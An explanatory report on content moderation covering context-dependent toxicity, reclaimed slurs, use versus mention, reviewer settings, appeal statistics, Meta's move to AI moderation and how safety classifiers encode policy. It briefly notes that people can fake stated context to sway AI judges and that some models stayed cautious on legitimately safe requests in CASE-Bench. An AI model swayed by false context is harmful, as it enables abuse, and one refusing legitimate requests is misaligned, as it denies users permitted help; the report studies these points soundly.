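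### Why a classifier that ignores context can still score well

Most posts in a random sample are harmless whatever came before them. People on Wikipedia talk pages mostly discuss sources and wording, and no previous comment would make "I've added the citation" abusive. If context changes 5% of labels, a classifier that isn't given the context can still match the in-context labels on 95% of posts.

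Pavlopoulos and colleagues trained several classifiers with and without the previous comment and found no consistent improvement from including it. Two models that had learned from much larger datasets seemed to gain slightly, but neither difference was statistically significant. AUC, which measures how well a model ranks toxic comments above harmless ones (50% is chance), rose from 79% to 82% for Perspective, Google's toxicity-scoring service, and from 78% to 82% for a version of the language model BERT. The other models had little to learn from, since even the training data labelled in context contained only about 90 toxic comments, and context mattered for only some of those.

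The 95% figure is misleading, however. A classifier that perfectly reproduced the labels people gave the 250 Wikipedia comments without context would flag 11 comments, of which 7 are toxic in context, and would miss 9 of the 16 that are toxic in context. Measured against the in-context labels, its accuracy would be 94.8%, but its precision would be 64% and its recall 44%. These counts are tiny, and the differences between the two sets of labels partly reflect ordinary disagreement between raters. The same thing can happen wherever violations are rare, because a small share of changed labels can then equal a large share of all violations.

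Xenos and colleagues found that adding the previous post to Perspective's input noticeably reduced its errors only on posts where seeing that context had changed people's toxicity scores by at least 0.2. In the results for the whole sample, posts that didn't need context hid this benefit. They therefore proposed a separate task, context sensitivity estimation, which is to predict how much a post's toxicity score would change if people saw the previous post. Their best model did this from the post alone, with an AUC of 80%. This is plausible because a reply like "NO!!" obviously depends on what came before.

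Such a model can find context-dependent posts for training data. When the researchers used it to pick 250 posts from two million, the selection contained clearly more of them than 250 random posts did. Moderators can also use it to decide when to open the thread, but it may miss posts that give no hint that they need context, such as "See you at the school gates".

### Who is speaking

Members of a group sometimes use a slur for that group as a term of pride or affection, a practice known as reclamation. Many policies allow this, so the same sentence can be acceptable from a gay man and a violation from someone mocking him.

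Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, varied the speaker while holding the text fixed. They collected 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs aimed at Black people, LGBTQ people or women, and recruited 21 annotators from those communities. The annotators said whether a moderation model should report each post as hate speech, first assuming that its author belonged to the targeted group and then assuming that the author did not. For the slurs against Black and LGBTQ people, they generally wanted fewer posts reported when they assumed the author belonged to the group. The slur against women, which is now common in everyday speech and even in brand names, did not show this pattern. When annotators considered a post derogatory, they tended to give the same answer under both assumptions.

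Even when annotators knew who was speaking, their agreement on whether to report a post was low, ranging from −0.06 to 0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The annotators came from networks of AI researchers and had no training for the task, so the figures may not carry over to professional moderators. But a policy that says "in-group use is allowed" still leaves a lot to the reviewer's judgment, even when the reviewer knows who is speaking.

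The Oversight Board's *Reclaiming Arabic words* (2022) concerns an Instagram account about queer narratives in Arabic culture. The account had posted a series of pictures of Arabic words that people use against men they consider effeminate. The words alone were almost all slurs, but the caption explained that the user had been abused with one of the terms and wanted to take back their power, according to Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Post Containing Pictures*.

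Meta removed the post, restored it on appeal, removed it again after another report and then upheld the removal on a fifth review. The Oversight Board overturned that decision under the policy as it stood. It found that the post fell under two exceptions, one for slurs used self-referentially or in an empowering way and one for quoting hate speech to condemn it or raise awareness. The Board also repeated its principle from earlier cases that users don't have to state their intention outright if the context makes it clear.

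Meta still makes this mistake. In June 2026 the Oversight Board published a decision on five more removals of posts that used slurs self-referentially or positively, all of which Meta reversed after the Board raised them. Meta's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) describes one of them, a Greek podcast clip in which a transgender drag queen uses a slur to describe themselves. Meta's *Post Honoring Lesbian Relationships* (2026) describes a case from two months earlier, in which two images in an Instagram post honouring the love stories of older lesbians in Brazil used a reclaimed slur. These cases don't show how often the error occurs, because the Board selects cases rather than sampling Meta's removals at random.

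### Quoting, reporting and counterspeech

People repeat hateful words in order to report abuse, teach history or argue back. Philosophers distinguish using a word from mentioning it. "Bananas have a peel" uses the word "bananas", while "'Bananas' has seven letters" mentions it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) applies this distinction to moderation. A person who writes "Jews are born greedy" is using a hateful claim. A person who writes that this charge comes from medieval stereotypes is mentioning it. Most hate speech policies would prohibit the first post and allow the second.

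The researchers took pairs of posts, one making a hateful or false claim and the other rebutting it. They first asked models whether each post used the claim or only mentioned it. GPT-4, the best model tested, mistook mention for use in 20% of the replies to hate speech and 23% of the replies to misinformation. They then asked directly whether each post was hate speech or misinformation. GPT-4 did better on this question but still wrongly flagged 9% of the replies to hate speech and 10% of the replies to misinformation. The two kinds of error were related. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 16% of the replies it had mistaken for use, compared with 5% of those it had classified correctly.

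Error rates varied by topic. GPT-3.5 wrongly flagged 14% of replies defending Jewish people and less than 1% of replies defending migrants. Errors were also more common in replies with quotation marks, even though the marks ought to help. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 25% of the misinformation replies with quotation marks and 10% of those without. This is probably because people quote word for word when the original is especially nasty, so their replies contain worse language. Few replies had quotation marks, so the exact percentages are unreliable.

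A better prompt removed most of the errors. The researchers gave GPT-4 the definition of use and mention, told it that mentioning a hateful claim does not make a post hateful, included examples and had it reason step by step. Wrongly flagged replies to hate speech fell from 8.9% to 1.6%, while the share of real hate speech it caught fell only from 80% to 78%. GPT-4 is now an old model and these error rates are out of date, but the experiment shows that a model can fail because its prompt leaves out a piece of policy, in this case how to treat quotation.

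The test was also easier than real moderation because many of the replies were sincere rebuttals from experts or recruited volunteers. On a real platform, some people put a slur in quotation marks so that they can say it. Gligorić and colleagues acknowledge that mentioning can hide a speaker's intention and that people can use counterspeech to harass opponents. A rule that always permits mention would also allow those posts.

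### Audience, place and time

The effect of audience is most obvious when a policy treats children differently from adults. The same company, applying the same rules, may allow a frank description of sex in a forum for adults and forbid it in a game for ten-year-olds.

Words also change meaning between places. Meta had put "zamel", one of the words in the Arabic case, on its slur lists for both its "Arabic" and "Maghreb" markets. After an audit in February 2022, Meta removed it from the "Arabic" list but kept it on the "Maghreb" list, according to the Oversight Board. Some annotators in the study by Chance and colleagues noticed that "f\*g", a slur for gay men, also means a cigarette in Britain and Australia. Perspective's identity attack score for "Smoking 20 f\*gs at once is insanity" was 0.70 higher than the share of annotators who would report the sentence.

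A word can have several meanings within one country. The Oversight Board's *Excessive Ban Suppressed Kenyan Political Speech* concerns a term that Meta treated as an ethnic slur. Experts told the Board that the term has various colloquial meanings and that its discriminatory overtones can vary, and the Board overturned the removal. A slur list records that a word can be an insult in some market, but deciding whether it is one in a given post still requires reading the post.

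Whether a comment is toxic can also depend on current events. *Large Language Models for Toxic Language Detection in Low-Resource Balkan Languages* (2025) gives the example "Why did they elect a sick person?" Human annotators called the comment toxic because it referred to a Serbian politician who had struggled during an interview. Every model in the study missed it until the researchers added that information.

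### Whether language models use the context they receive

Older studies found mixed results from giving classifiers more context. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reviews several of them. In one, adding usernames and article titles raised F1 by 5 points, and in another, adding earlier replies raised it by 6 points for identifying the targets of hate speech. But generic context often made no difference or worsened performance. Language models can read a description of the situation without special training, so the question is whether the description changes their verdicts when it should.

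In *CASE-Bench*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2025) tested how context affects judgments about requests to AI systems. They took 450 requests that look harmful and wrote two contexts for each, one meant to make answering safe and one meant to make it unsafe. The contexts specify details such as who is asking and why. For example, a question about how a poison works might come from a toxicology student in one context and from someone planning a murder in the other. About 21 crowd workers judged each of the 900 combinations, and the context had a large and statistically significant effect on their judgments.

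Stanford AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench* page lists how often seven models agreed with the human majority. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was highest at 89%, Llama 3 70B reached 86%, and GPT-4o was lowest at 78%. A model that ignored the context could score no more than 50% on pairs where the human verdict changed. The verdict surely didn't change in every pair, but scores this high are hard to reach without using the context. Sun and colleagues found notable mismatches with people in the safe contexts, particularly among commercial models, which suggests that some models stay cautious even when the context gives a legitimate reason for the request. All seven models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to current ones.

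Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion with 13 newer models, including GPT-5.2. They wrote 194 English prompts containing slang or references to events from after July 2024, which the models' training data was unlikely to cover, and supplied a short explanation of the unfamiliar term. The explanations raised F1 by 0.06 on average. The gain was 0.09 for GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, while Qwen3 did slightly worse. On a second set of 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, explanations of regional terms did not consistently help, and the models kept the same verdict on over 70% of prompts. Irrelevant explanations did little harm on either set.

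The title of that paper is too strong for these results. The explanations only helped the model understand the prompt and never changed the correct verdict, so a model that was right the first time should have kept its answer. The researchers think most of the models already knew the regional terms. They also found that models changed their verdicts more often on prompts with rarer words, as one would expect if models use explanations mainly when they need them. CASE-Bench is the better test of whether context can reverse a decision, and the models did fairly well on it.

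Extra information can also change verdicts without improving the model's understanding. In the Balkan study, short descriptions of the video or post under discussion raised the share of toxic comments that models caught by 12 percentage points on average. GPT-3.5 Turbo missed 480 toxic comments with the descriptions and 811 without them. Some of that improvement surely came from better understanding, as with the sick politician, but a model that flagged more comments of every kind would also catch more toxic ones. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) reports the opposite effect. Telling the classifier ShieldGemma that reclaimed slurs are allowed made it more lenient towards derogatory uses as well. A test of context therefore needs both cases where context should make the verdict stricter and cases where it should make it more lenient, as CASE-Bench has.

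### What context costs

Reading a thread takes longer than reading a post. Xenos and colleagues describe labelling in context as expensive and slow, partly because it is hard to be sure that people have considered the context at all. A language model has to process more text for every decision. Looking up the context only for posts that seem to need it would avoid most of this extra work, but would miss posts that need it and show no sign of it.

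Using speaker context reduces users' privacy. A platform that wants to allow in-group slurs has to know, or guess, who belongs to the group. *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE* (2026) used a language model to estimate from each user's tweet and profile how likely the user was to be LGBTQ+. The researchers trained a second model on those estimates and used the result to help detect reclaimed slurs in Italian and Spanish. The system performed about as well as an ordinary classifier that made no such guesses, which suggests that the method would do little to improve moderation. A platform that adopted it would also hold a record of its users' probable sexual orientation, which could endanger them in countries that punish homosexuality.

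Users can also fake context. Anyone can write "proud gay man" in a profile, put a slur in quotation marks or tell a chatbot that they are a toxicology student. In CASE-Bench the stated context is true by design, so a model that relies on it gets the right answer. In deployment that reliance is a weakness, and Alloula and colleagues warn that models that adapt more readily to supplied information are also more vulnerable to false information. Context is harder to fake when the platform has its own record of it, such as what other people said earlier in a thread or how an account has behaved for years. The platform usually has only the user's word for who they are and what they intend.

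## How the review setting changes a decision

Two reviewers can read the same conversation under the same policy and reach different verdicts because of how the platform organises their work. Verdicts depend on the wording of the question, the reviewer's background, and whether the reviewer may consider a user's intention or must apply the rule literally.

### Asking about facts and asking about violations

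Suppose a forum bans obscene language. It could ask reviewers whether a comment breaks the rule, or ask whether the comment contains obscene language and have software count every "yes" as a violation. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found in *Judging facts, judging norms* that the two methods give different results, although they ought to give the same one.

The researchers wrote four simple rules: a dress code, a policy on school meals, a code for dogs in apartment buildings and guidelines for forum comments. Each rule banned three features, such as high sugar content. For each rule, they collected 2,000 images or comments and recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. Twenty people per item said whether each feature was present, without seeing the rule. The researchers counted a violation if a person reported any of the three features. Another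 twenty people read the rule, said whether the item broke it and then picked the features that justified their answer.

The factual questions led to more verdicts of a violation under all four rules. The average gap was between 15 and 20 percentage points for meals and dogs, and less than 8 points for clothing and comments. The two groups' verdicts showed a statistically significant difference for 38% of the meals but only 3.5% of the comments. Chance alone could produce the figure for comments, because the test can give a false alarm up to 5% of the time. The average shift for comments was statistically significant, but the evidence is weakest for the comment rule, which most resembles content moderation.

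Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they know they are judging a violation, because a wrong verdict, unlike a wrong factual answer, may harm somebody. They didn't test this explanation directly, but they tested some others. The gap remained when they told the factual group what the judgment was for, such as deciding whether clothes suited an office or school. Whether people gave their verdict before or after listing the features also made no significant difference.

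Some of the gap may come from asking three questions instead of one. If people answered "yes" by mistake 3% of the time, one question would flag 3% of harmless items, while three would flag about 9%. The factual group also reported 11 of the 12 individual features more often, which suggests that the number of questions doesn't explain the whole gap. But people who had just said an item was fine had little reason to list any features afterwards.

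The researchers then trained models on each kind of label and tested them against people's direct verdicts. The models trained on factual labels were less accurate and wrongly flagged more items. Accuracy fell about as much as it would from corrupting 20–40% of the training labels or discarding 50–95% of the training data. The models were small by today's standards, but a larger model trained on the same labels would probably learn the same strictness. LinkedIn splits a spam policy into separate yes-or-no themes, which resembles the factual approach, so its method may also flag more than a reviewer who judges the policy as a whole.

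This treats the direct verdicts as correct, which is reasonable if the aim is to reproduce what reviewers would decide. A platform that wants to enforce its rule literally might prefer the factual labels and regard the reviewers' leniency as the mistake.

### Applying a rule and giving an opinion

People who label posts as hateful may be applying a policy or giving their own opinion. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls labelling "prescriptive" if everyone has to apply one written view and "descriptive" if it records what each person thinks. A platform that enforces its own policy needs prescriptive labels, while a researcher studying what different people find hateful needs descriptive ones. Balagopalan and colleagues use "descriptive" differently, for their factual questions.

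Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 people into three groups, which all labelled the same 200 tweets. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 74% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Short definition | 73% | 0.15 |
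| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 94% | 0.78 |

Asking people about criteria made no difference unless they also had detailed guidelines. The group with only a short definition disagreed about much the same posts as the group giving personal opinions, so its members had probably fallen back on their own views. Many of the public hate speech datasets that gave annotators only a brief definition probably have the same problem. But high agreement doesn't prove the labels are right, because twenty people can all misread a guideline in the same way.

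When people give opinions, they may disagree because their beliefs differ rather than because someone made a mistake or the policy has a gap. A majority vote would then hide the minority's view.

Even when reviewers agree on a verdict, they may have relied on different guidelines. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that reviewers record which guideline they applied to each item along with their verdict. When two reviewers disagree, a platform could then tell whether they applied different guidelines or interpreted the same one differently.

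### Who the reviewer is

Röttger and colleagues cite several studies in which labels varied with people's backgrounds. Sap and colleagues found that non-Black annotators were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. Kumar and colleagues found that LGBTQ+ people and young adults were more likely than others to rate random social media comments as toxic. Jiang and colleagues found that people across eight countries differed widely over how harmful sexually explicit language is, but people in all of them considered support for mass murder very harmful. A reviewer's background therefore probably matters more for some policies than for others.

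These studies mostly recorded opinions, so they don't show how much trained reviewers with a detailed policy would differ. Guidance does seem to help. In another experiment by Sap and colleagues, targeted instructions reduced but didn't eliminate racial bias in labelling. Measuring how a whole population would judge a post is also hard, because it takes dozens or even hundreds of people per post. One of the studies by Sap and colleagues had 641 annotators but covered only 15 posts.

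A majority vote can also discard specialist knowledge. If two of ten reviewers recognise a coded insult against their own group and the other eight miss it, the majority label is "harmless". Giving such posts only to members of the targeted group wouldn't settle every case, since Chance and colleagues recruited annotators from targeted communities who often disagreed about slurs.

Meta matches reviewers to posts by language and culture. It hires Spanish speakers from Mexico to review Mexican posts, for example, while reviewers anywhere can handle nudity. Meta's review tool highlights slurs according to the region where the review takes place, so one reviewer might see a word highlighted that another sees as plain text. A hurried reviewer could easily take the highlighting as a hint to remove the post.

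### Frontline reviewers, specialists and outside bodies

Most human review at Meta starts with a queue of posts that a reviewer judges one at a time. Meta's *How review teams work* explains that when software can't tell whether a post is bullying, it sends the post to reviewers with the right language and subject expertise. They can escalate it to specialists in the company's operations or policy teams.

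Frontline reviewers and specialists work under different instructions. The Oversight Board noted in one decision that Meta told its human reviewers to apply the letter of the policy and not evaluate intent, to keep their decisions consistent. But some of Meta's exceptions depend on intent, such as those for quoting a slur to condemn it, so frontline reviewers who follow that instruction may be unable to apply them. The Board accepted that reviewers handle too many posts to examine each one closely, and asked Meta for better instructions and better ways to escalate.

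The outcome can depend on whether a post reaches a specialist. Meta's cross-check programme gave certain users' posts extra review. If one of these posts appeared to break the rules, it stayed up while Meta reviewed it again under the full policy, including exceptions that depend on context. The Oversight Board criticised this as unequal treatment, because ordinary users' posts were much less likely to reach anyone who could apply the full range of rules. Under the same policy, a sentence could stay up when posted by a user on Meta's list but be removed when posted by someone else.

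Users can appeal to the company and, in some cases, to an outside body such as the Oversight Board, which checks Meta's decisions against the company's policies, values and human rights commitments. This is a broader standard than the one frontline reviewers apply, so the Board can overturn a decision even if the reviewer followed every instruction.

The EU's Digital Services Act also lets people take disputes to certified bodies outside the courts. One of these is Appeals Centre Europe, which handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), the centre considers posts that platforms left up, as well as posts they removed and accounts they suspended.

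### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

More than three-quarters of Appeals Centre Europe's decisions between November 2024 and August 2025 went against the platform, according to TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*. This doesn't show that platforms get three-quarters of all their moderation decisions wrong.

Some of those reversals were defaults, in which Appeals Centre Europe ruled for the user without seeing the content because the platform didn't send it. A default doesn't show that the platform's decision was wrong. In its next report, the Appeals Centre said that platforms had been unable or unwilling to provide the content in the vast majority of disputes about suspended accounts.

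Even if every reversal followed a full review, the rate would still reflect who chose to appeal. Let *e* be the share of removals that are wrong, *w* the share of wrongly moderated users who appeal and *r* the share of correctly moderated users who appeal. If the appeal body always decides correctly, then:

reversal rate = *ew* / (*ew* + (1 − *e*)*r*)

Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts and 100 of those removals are wrong. If 30% of the wrongly moderated users appeal and 5% of the others do, the appeal body receives 30 valid appeals and 45 invalid ones. It reverses 40% of the decisions it reviews, although only 10% of the removals were wrong. The reversal rate equals the error rate only if both groups are equally likely to appeal.

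The Oversight Board's cases are even less representative. Under its charter, the Board must choose cases with "the greatest potential to guide future decisions and policies", according to Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Special Collection of the Case Law on Freedom of Expression* (2022). Meta also refers cases to the Board and says it picks the most challenging ones (Meta, 2023). The Board's summary decisions cover only cases in which Meta reversed its original decision after the Board selected them.

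The approval rate for appeals also depends on which appeals are counted. *Appeals by Reporters*, from Tumblr's owner Automattic, lists appeals from people whose reports of content the company had turned down. Automattic approved 1, rejected 8 and classed 144 as invalid, mostly because they weren't really appeals. The approval rate is 1% if the invalid ones are included and 11% if they aren't.

Reviewing a random sample of removals is a better way to estimate how often they are wrong. Meta's *Precision* describes this method, and the company now publishes the results alongside wrongful removals as a share of everything posted. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put precision above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, which the company summarised as about one wrongful removal in ten. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives about 91% and 92% for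 the first half of 2026.

These numbers aren't skewed by which users appeal, but they still depend on how Meta's reviewers label the samples. Reviewer training has shifted Meta's estimates of prevalence in other cases besides the apparent rise in nudity on Instagram. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) gives the same explanation for a rise in violent and graphic content on Facebook, and Meta gave it again for increases in several categories in the third quarter of 2025. Such changes in labeling could also raise or lower precision even if Meta removed the same posts.

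### Meta's move from human reviewers to AI

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would use more advanced AI in enforcement over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. People would still write the policies, evaluate the systems and make the highest-risk decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police.

Meta published early results with the announcement. One system caught twice as many posts containing banned sexual solicitation as human review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Another stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught before. User reports of accounts impersonating the most-impersonated celebrities fell by over 80%.

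Most of these examples involve scams, impersonation or stolen accounts, where there is usually a fact to check, such as whether an account belongs to the celebrity it names. The examples provide less evidence about hate speech or satire, where the correct answer may depend on intent. Employees' complaints to the Guardian in November were mainly about nuance, so Meta's success against scams doesn't refute them.

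According to Harrison Dupré, the employees also said that users now find it harder to get a bad decision corrected. One insider tried to contact certain teams about an issue and discovered that they no longer existed. Meta denied that its moderation was dysfunctional and said that people can still appeal.

These accounts are useful because employees can see failures that never appear in published statistics. But the accounts can't show how common those failures are, because staff hear mostly about cases that went wrong, and people whose colleagues are losing their jobs may judge the replacement harshly.

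It is also unclear how many appeals reach a person. Meta says that people make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that wrongly banned users can often appeal only through more AI. Both could be true if many appeals end before a person sees them. An AI system that reviews another's decisions may repeat the other's mistakes, especially if both were trained on the same data. The reversal rate could then fall even if the original decisions were no better.

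### What "13% fewer mistakes" means

Meta told the Guardian in November that its "latest tests" showed 13% fewer mistakes and 10% more violations found. The same figures appear in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which covered a Financial Times report from June. Either the results barely changed in five months or Meta was still quoting the old ones.

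The improvement is modest if the figures are right. Suppose human reviewers remove 1,000 posts, 900 of them correctly and 100 wrongly. With 10% more correct removals and 13% fewer wrongful ones, the AI would remove 990 posts correctly and 87 wrongly. Precision would rise from 90% to about 92%. This assumes that "mistakes" means wrongful removals. If the word also covers missed violations, the two percentages partly measure the same thing.

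Checking the claim would require reference labels for posts that both the AI and the human reviewers had judged. The sample would have to include posts that neither had flagged, because otherwise it would leave out the violations that both missed. The labelers shouldn't know what the AI or the reviewers had decided, since that might influence them. Meta would also need to say how much time and context the labelers had, and whether they could consider intent.

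That last point could explain part of the 13%. Suppose the experienced reviewers Meta uses for comparison are allowed to weigh intent and frontline reviewers are not. A frontline reviewer who follows instructions will then sometimes disagree with the experts, and the test will count that as a mistake. An AI system that is free to consider intent would have an advantage. Users might well benefit from the change, but giving human reviewers more discretion might have brought some of the same improvement.

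The training data could also favour the AI. According to heise online, the models were trained partly on human reviewers' past decisions on appeals. If those reviewers also provided the reference labels, the models would have learned to imitate the people whose labels they were scored against, including any errors those people tend to make.

The average could also hide the failures outside English that employees described. Suppose humans make 90 mistakes in widely spoken languages and 10 in all the others. If the AI makes 67 in the widely spoken languages and 20 in the others, it makes 13% fewer mistakes overall but twice as many in the less widely spoken languages.

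The comparison also leaves out appeals. In a hypothetical example, human reviewers make 100 mistakes and appeals correct 30, leaving 70. AI makes 87, but a weaker appeals process corrects only 10, leaving 77. A platform should therefore measure errors both before and after appeal, particularly while it is cutting the teams that handle difficult cases.

In March, Meta said it was also using AI to help measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this. Its next enforcement report showed nudity on Facebook falling from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% of views. Meta credits the fall to language models closing gaps in enforcement. That may be correct, but if AI also helped label the samples, some of the fall could come from the change in measurement. Meta could check by having human reviewers label some of the same samples using the old procedure.

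The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation*, published on October 1, 2026, announces research that will lead to guidance for the whole industry. The Board sees possible benefits in using language models, including fewer wrongful removals, better explanations for users, and less traumatic work for human reviewers. It also worries about bias, invented information, and difficulty with sarcasm and coded language.

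The Board has had early access to Meta's new system. It is asking the public how such systems compare with older classifiers and human reviewers, when the systems should pass cases to people, and how outsiders should test them. The Board had already called for independent oversight and more data on performance when Meta announced the change in March. But the Board's access is confidential, so outsiders can check its conclusions only if the Board or Meta publishes the underlying results.

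## Classifiers with fixed categories and classifiers that read the policy

Suppose the platform that bans every slur decides to ban only slurs used as attacks, so that "He called me a [slur] on the bus today" can stay up. How much work this takes depends on whether the platform's classifier has fixed categories or reads the policy.

| Where the policy enters | How the classifier reaches a verdict | How the platform changes the policy | Can it add an exception? |
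|---|---|---|---|
| Training labels | The model repeats patterns it learned from labelled posts | Relabel posts and retrain | Yes, after retraining |
| Threshold | A score at or above the threshold leads to a flag | Move the threshold | No |
| Prompt | The model receives the policy with the post and answers by it | Edit the text | Yes, if the model follows it |
| Library of past cases | The most similar cases vote | Relabel, add or remove cases | Yes, if the library has suitable cases |

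Many systems combine two or more of these.

### Categories set in training

A fixed-category classifier learns from posts that people or software have labelled under one policy. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. The trained model holds the policy only in those numbers, so nobody can change the policy it applies by editing text. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) reports that relabelling old data is often impractical when guidelines change, so a training set can end up with labels from both the old and new guidelines.

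OpenAI's free moderation endpoint has fixed categories. Its hate category covers eight characteristics, including race, religion and caste, and OpenAI classes hateful content about any other group, such as chess players, as harassment. "Veterans are parasites" is therefore harassment. This is a problem for a platform that protects veterans but lets people insult chess players, because the endpoint has no setting that separates the two. The sexual category excludes sex education, so a platform that wants to ban that too would need another tool.

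Developers can ignore a category, give each category its own threshold or add rules around the classifier. A film forum, for example, could ignore the violence score. Developers also need to know that only six of the thirteen categories apply to images. An image sent without text gets a score of 0 for the other seven, including hate, so a developer who relied on the hate score would let through every hateful image sent this way.

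Llama Guard, a series of open models from Meta, looks more flexible. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes Llama Guard 4, which receives an instruction, a list of 14 harm categories and a conversation. It labels the last message "safe" or "unsafe" and lists any categories it violates. If the last message came from a chatbot, the prompt includes the user's question as context. Developers can rewrite the category descriptions, so a medical company could delete the default ban on specialised medical advice.

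But Llama Guard learned its categories in training, which can interfere with how it applies a new description. In 2024 a user complained in *Llama Guard 2 with custom categories not producing good outputs* that the model kept answering "safe" when a message clearly violated a category the user had added. This is only one complaint, but a later test also suggests the problem. In Zentropi's *CoPE-B-A4B*, Llama Guard 4 averaged an F1 of 52% across seven topics when the test supplied its own policies, while Gemma 4, a general-purpose model, averaged 76%. Zentropi makes a competing classifier, which could bias the test against Llama Guard, but it doesn't make Gemma.

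### What a threshold can change

Developers can also get a score from Llama Guard. Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B* explains that the score is the probability the model gives to "unsafe" as the first word of its answer, and that developers can set a threshold on it. The score measures how sure the model is, not how serious the violation is. A mild insult that plainly fits a category might score 0.99 and an ambiguous death threat 0.6, so a platform that raised the threshold to tolerate minor offences would let the threat through before the insult.

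In *FlexGuard*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to score severity instead. The score runs from 0 to 100 in five equal bands: benign, low, moderate, high and extreme. A strict platform flags everything from 20 up, a moderate one from 40 and a loose one from 60. A platform with its own labelled examples can choose the threshold that gives the best F1 on them, or weigh the harm from false positives against the harm from false negatives.

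The test used 2,000 prompts to AI systems and 2,000 exchanges in which the classifier judged the response. Each item had a severity level, which determined the correct verdict at each of the three strictness levels. The table shows the average and the lowest F1 across the three strictness levels.

| System | Prompts: average | Prompts: worst | Responses: average | Responses: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
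| FlexGuard, tuned thresholds | 81.8% | 78.3% | 80.3% | 75.8% |
| FlexGuard, thresholds of 20, 40 and 60 | 80.3% | 76.6% | 78.7% | 75.8% |
| Doubao-1.8, strictness described in the prompt | 77.3% | 73.8% | 76.1% | 73.5% |
| GPT-5, strictness described in the prompt | 73.3% | 71.0% | 77.4% | 74.1% |
| Qwen3Guard, tuned thresholds | 75.1% | 67.1% | 76.6% | 69.2% |
| WildGuard, tuned thresholds | 70.8% | 59.2% | 65.3% | 54.6% |

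FlexGuard did best, but the other classifiers are probably less brittle than they appear from these scores. Half the test items are benign and the other four severity levels are equally common, so violations make up 50% of the items under the strict rule and only 25% under the loose one. F1 normally falls when violations become rarer. A classifier that caught 85% of violations and wrongly flagged 15% of allowed items under both rules would have an F1 of 85% under the strict rule and 74% under the loose one. Qwen3Guard's F1 on prompts fell from 83% to 67%, while FlexGuard's fell only from 84% to 78%. The lower share of violations could explain much of Qwen3Guard's drop.

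WildGuard's results look like a tuning failure. Its F1 on responses was 66.67% under the strict rule, where half the items are violations, and 54.55% under the moderate rule, where 37.5% are. Flagging every item would give exactly the same scores. The threshold that gave WildGuard 74.6% under the loose rule would have scored at least 56% under the moderate rule, so the tuning missed a better threshold.

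The way the test was labeled may also have helped FlexGuard. A language model drafted the labels and people corrected them. Ding and colleagues report that the drafts agreed with people on 69.9% of prompts and 63.2% of responses. They give identical figures for Doubao-1.6-Pro, the model whose scores FlexGuard learned from, so that model probably drafted the labels too. FlexGuard's advantage is mainly in adjusting to different levels of strictness. On public benchmarks with one fixed set of labels, it averaged 84.0% on prompts, level with Qwen3Guard's loose setting and just behind another classifier, BingoGuard.

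However good the score, a threshold cannot add an exception. Let *s*(*x*) be the score of post *x* and *t* the threshold. The classifier flags the set

*F*(*t*) = {*x* : *s*(*x*) ≥ *t*}

Raising *t* can only remove posts from this set, starting with the lowest scores, and lowering it can only add posts. An exception has to take some high-scoring posts out of the set while keeping others that score lower. OpenAI's frame from a war film scored 0.86 for violence. If a photograph of a real assault scored 0.70, no threshold could allow the frame and ban the photograph, because it would have to be both above 0.86 and no higher than 0.70.

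The same problem arises when a platform relaxes one part of a policy and tightens another. Meta's 2025 rewrite stopped prohibiting the claim that gay people are mentally ill and began prohibiting arguments for incarcerating a protected group. The first statement would have to score higher than the second to fit the old policy, but lower to fit the new one, so changing the threshold can't make the same scores fit both. Separate thresholds for each category wouldn't help, because both statements are in the hate category.

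### Putting the policy in the prompt

Each time a policy-reading classifier judges a post, its prompt contains an instruction, the policy and the post. The model answers with a label, sometimes after reasoning about the post. To allow the bus post, the platform adds a sentence to the policy saying that people may report slurs used against them.

But models also respond to wording changes that don't change the rule. Palla and colleagues at Spotify tested this with GPT-4o-mini on 2,115 playlist requests that moderators had labelled. They wrote one policy in several styles with roughly the same meaning. The model was most accurate with a version that used bullet points and sections, and least accurate with a wordy version. Putting the policy in a structured data format (XML, YAML or JSON) also changed accuracy.

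Two of the versions, one concise and one with altered punctuation, were almost equally accurate, at 78.97% and 78.90%. But they gave different verdicts on some of the same requests, and their accuracy differed by category. Each was wrong about 21% of the time, so they could have disagreed on as many as 42% of requests if their mistakes never overlapped. The paper doesn't give the actual figure, and some of the disagreement may be random, since a model can answer the same prompt differently on another run. A platform that compared only overall accuracy could change many users' outcomes by editing punctuation, without noticing.

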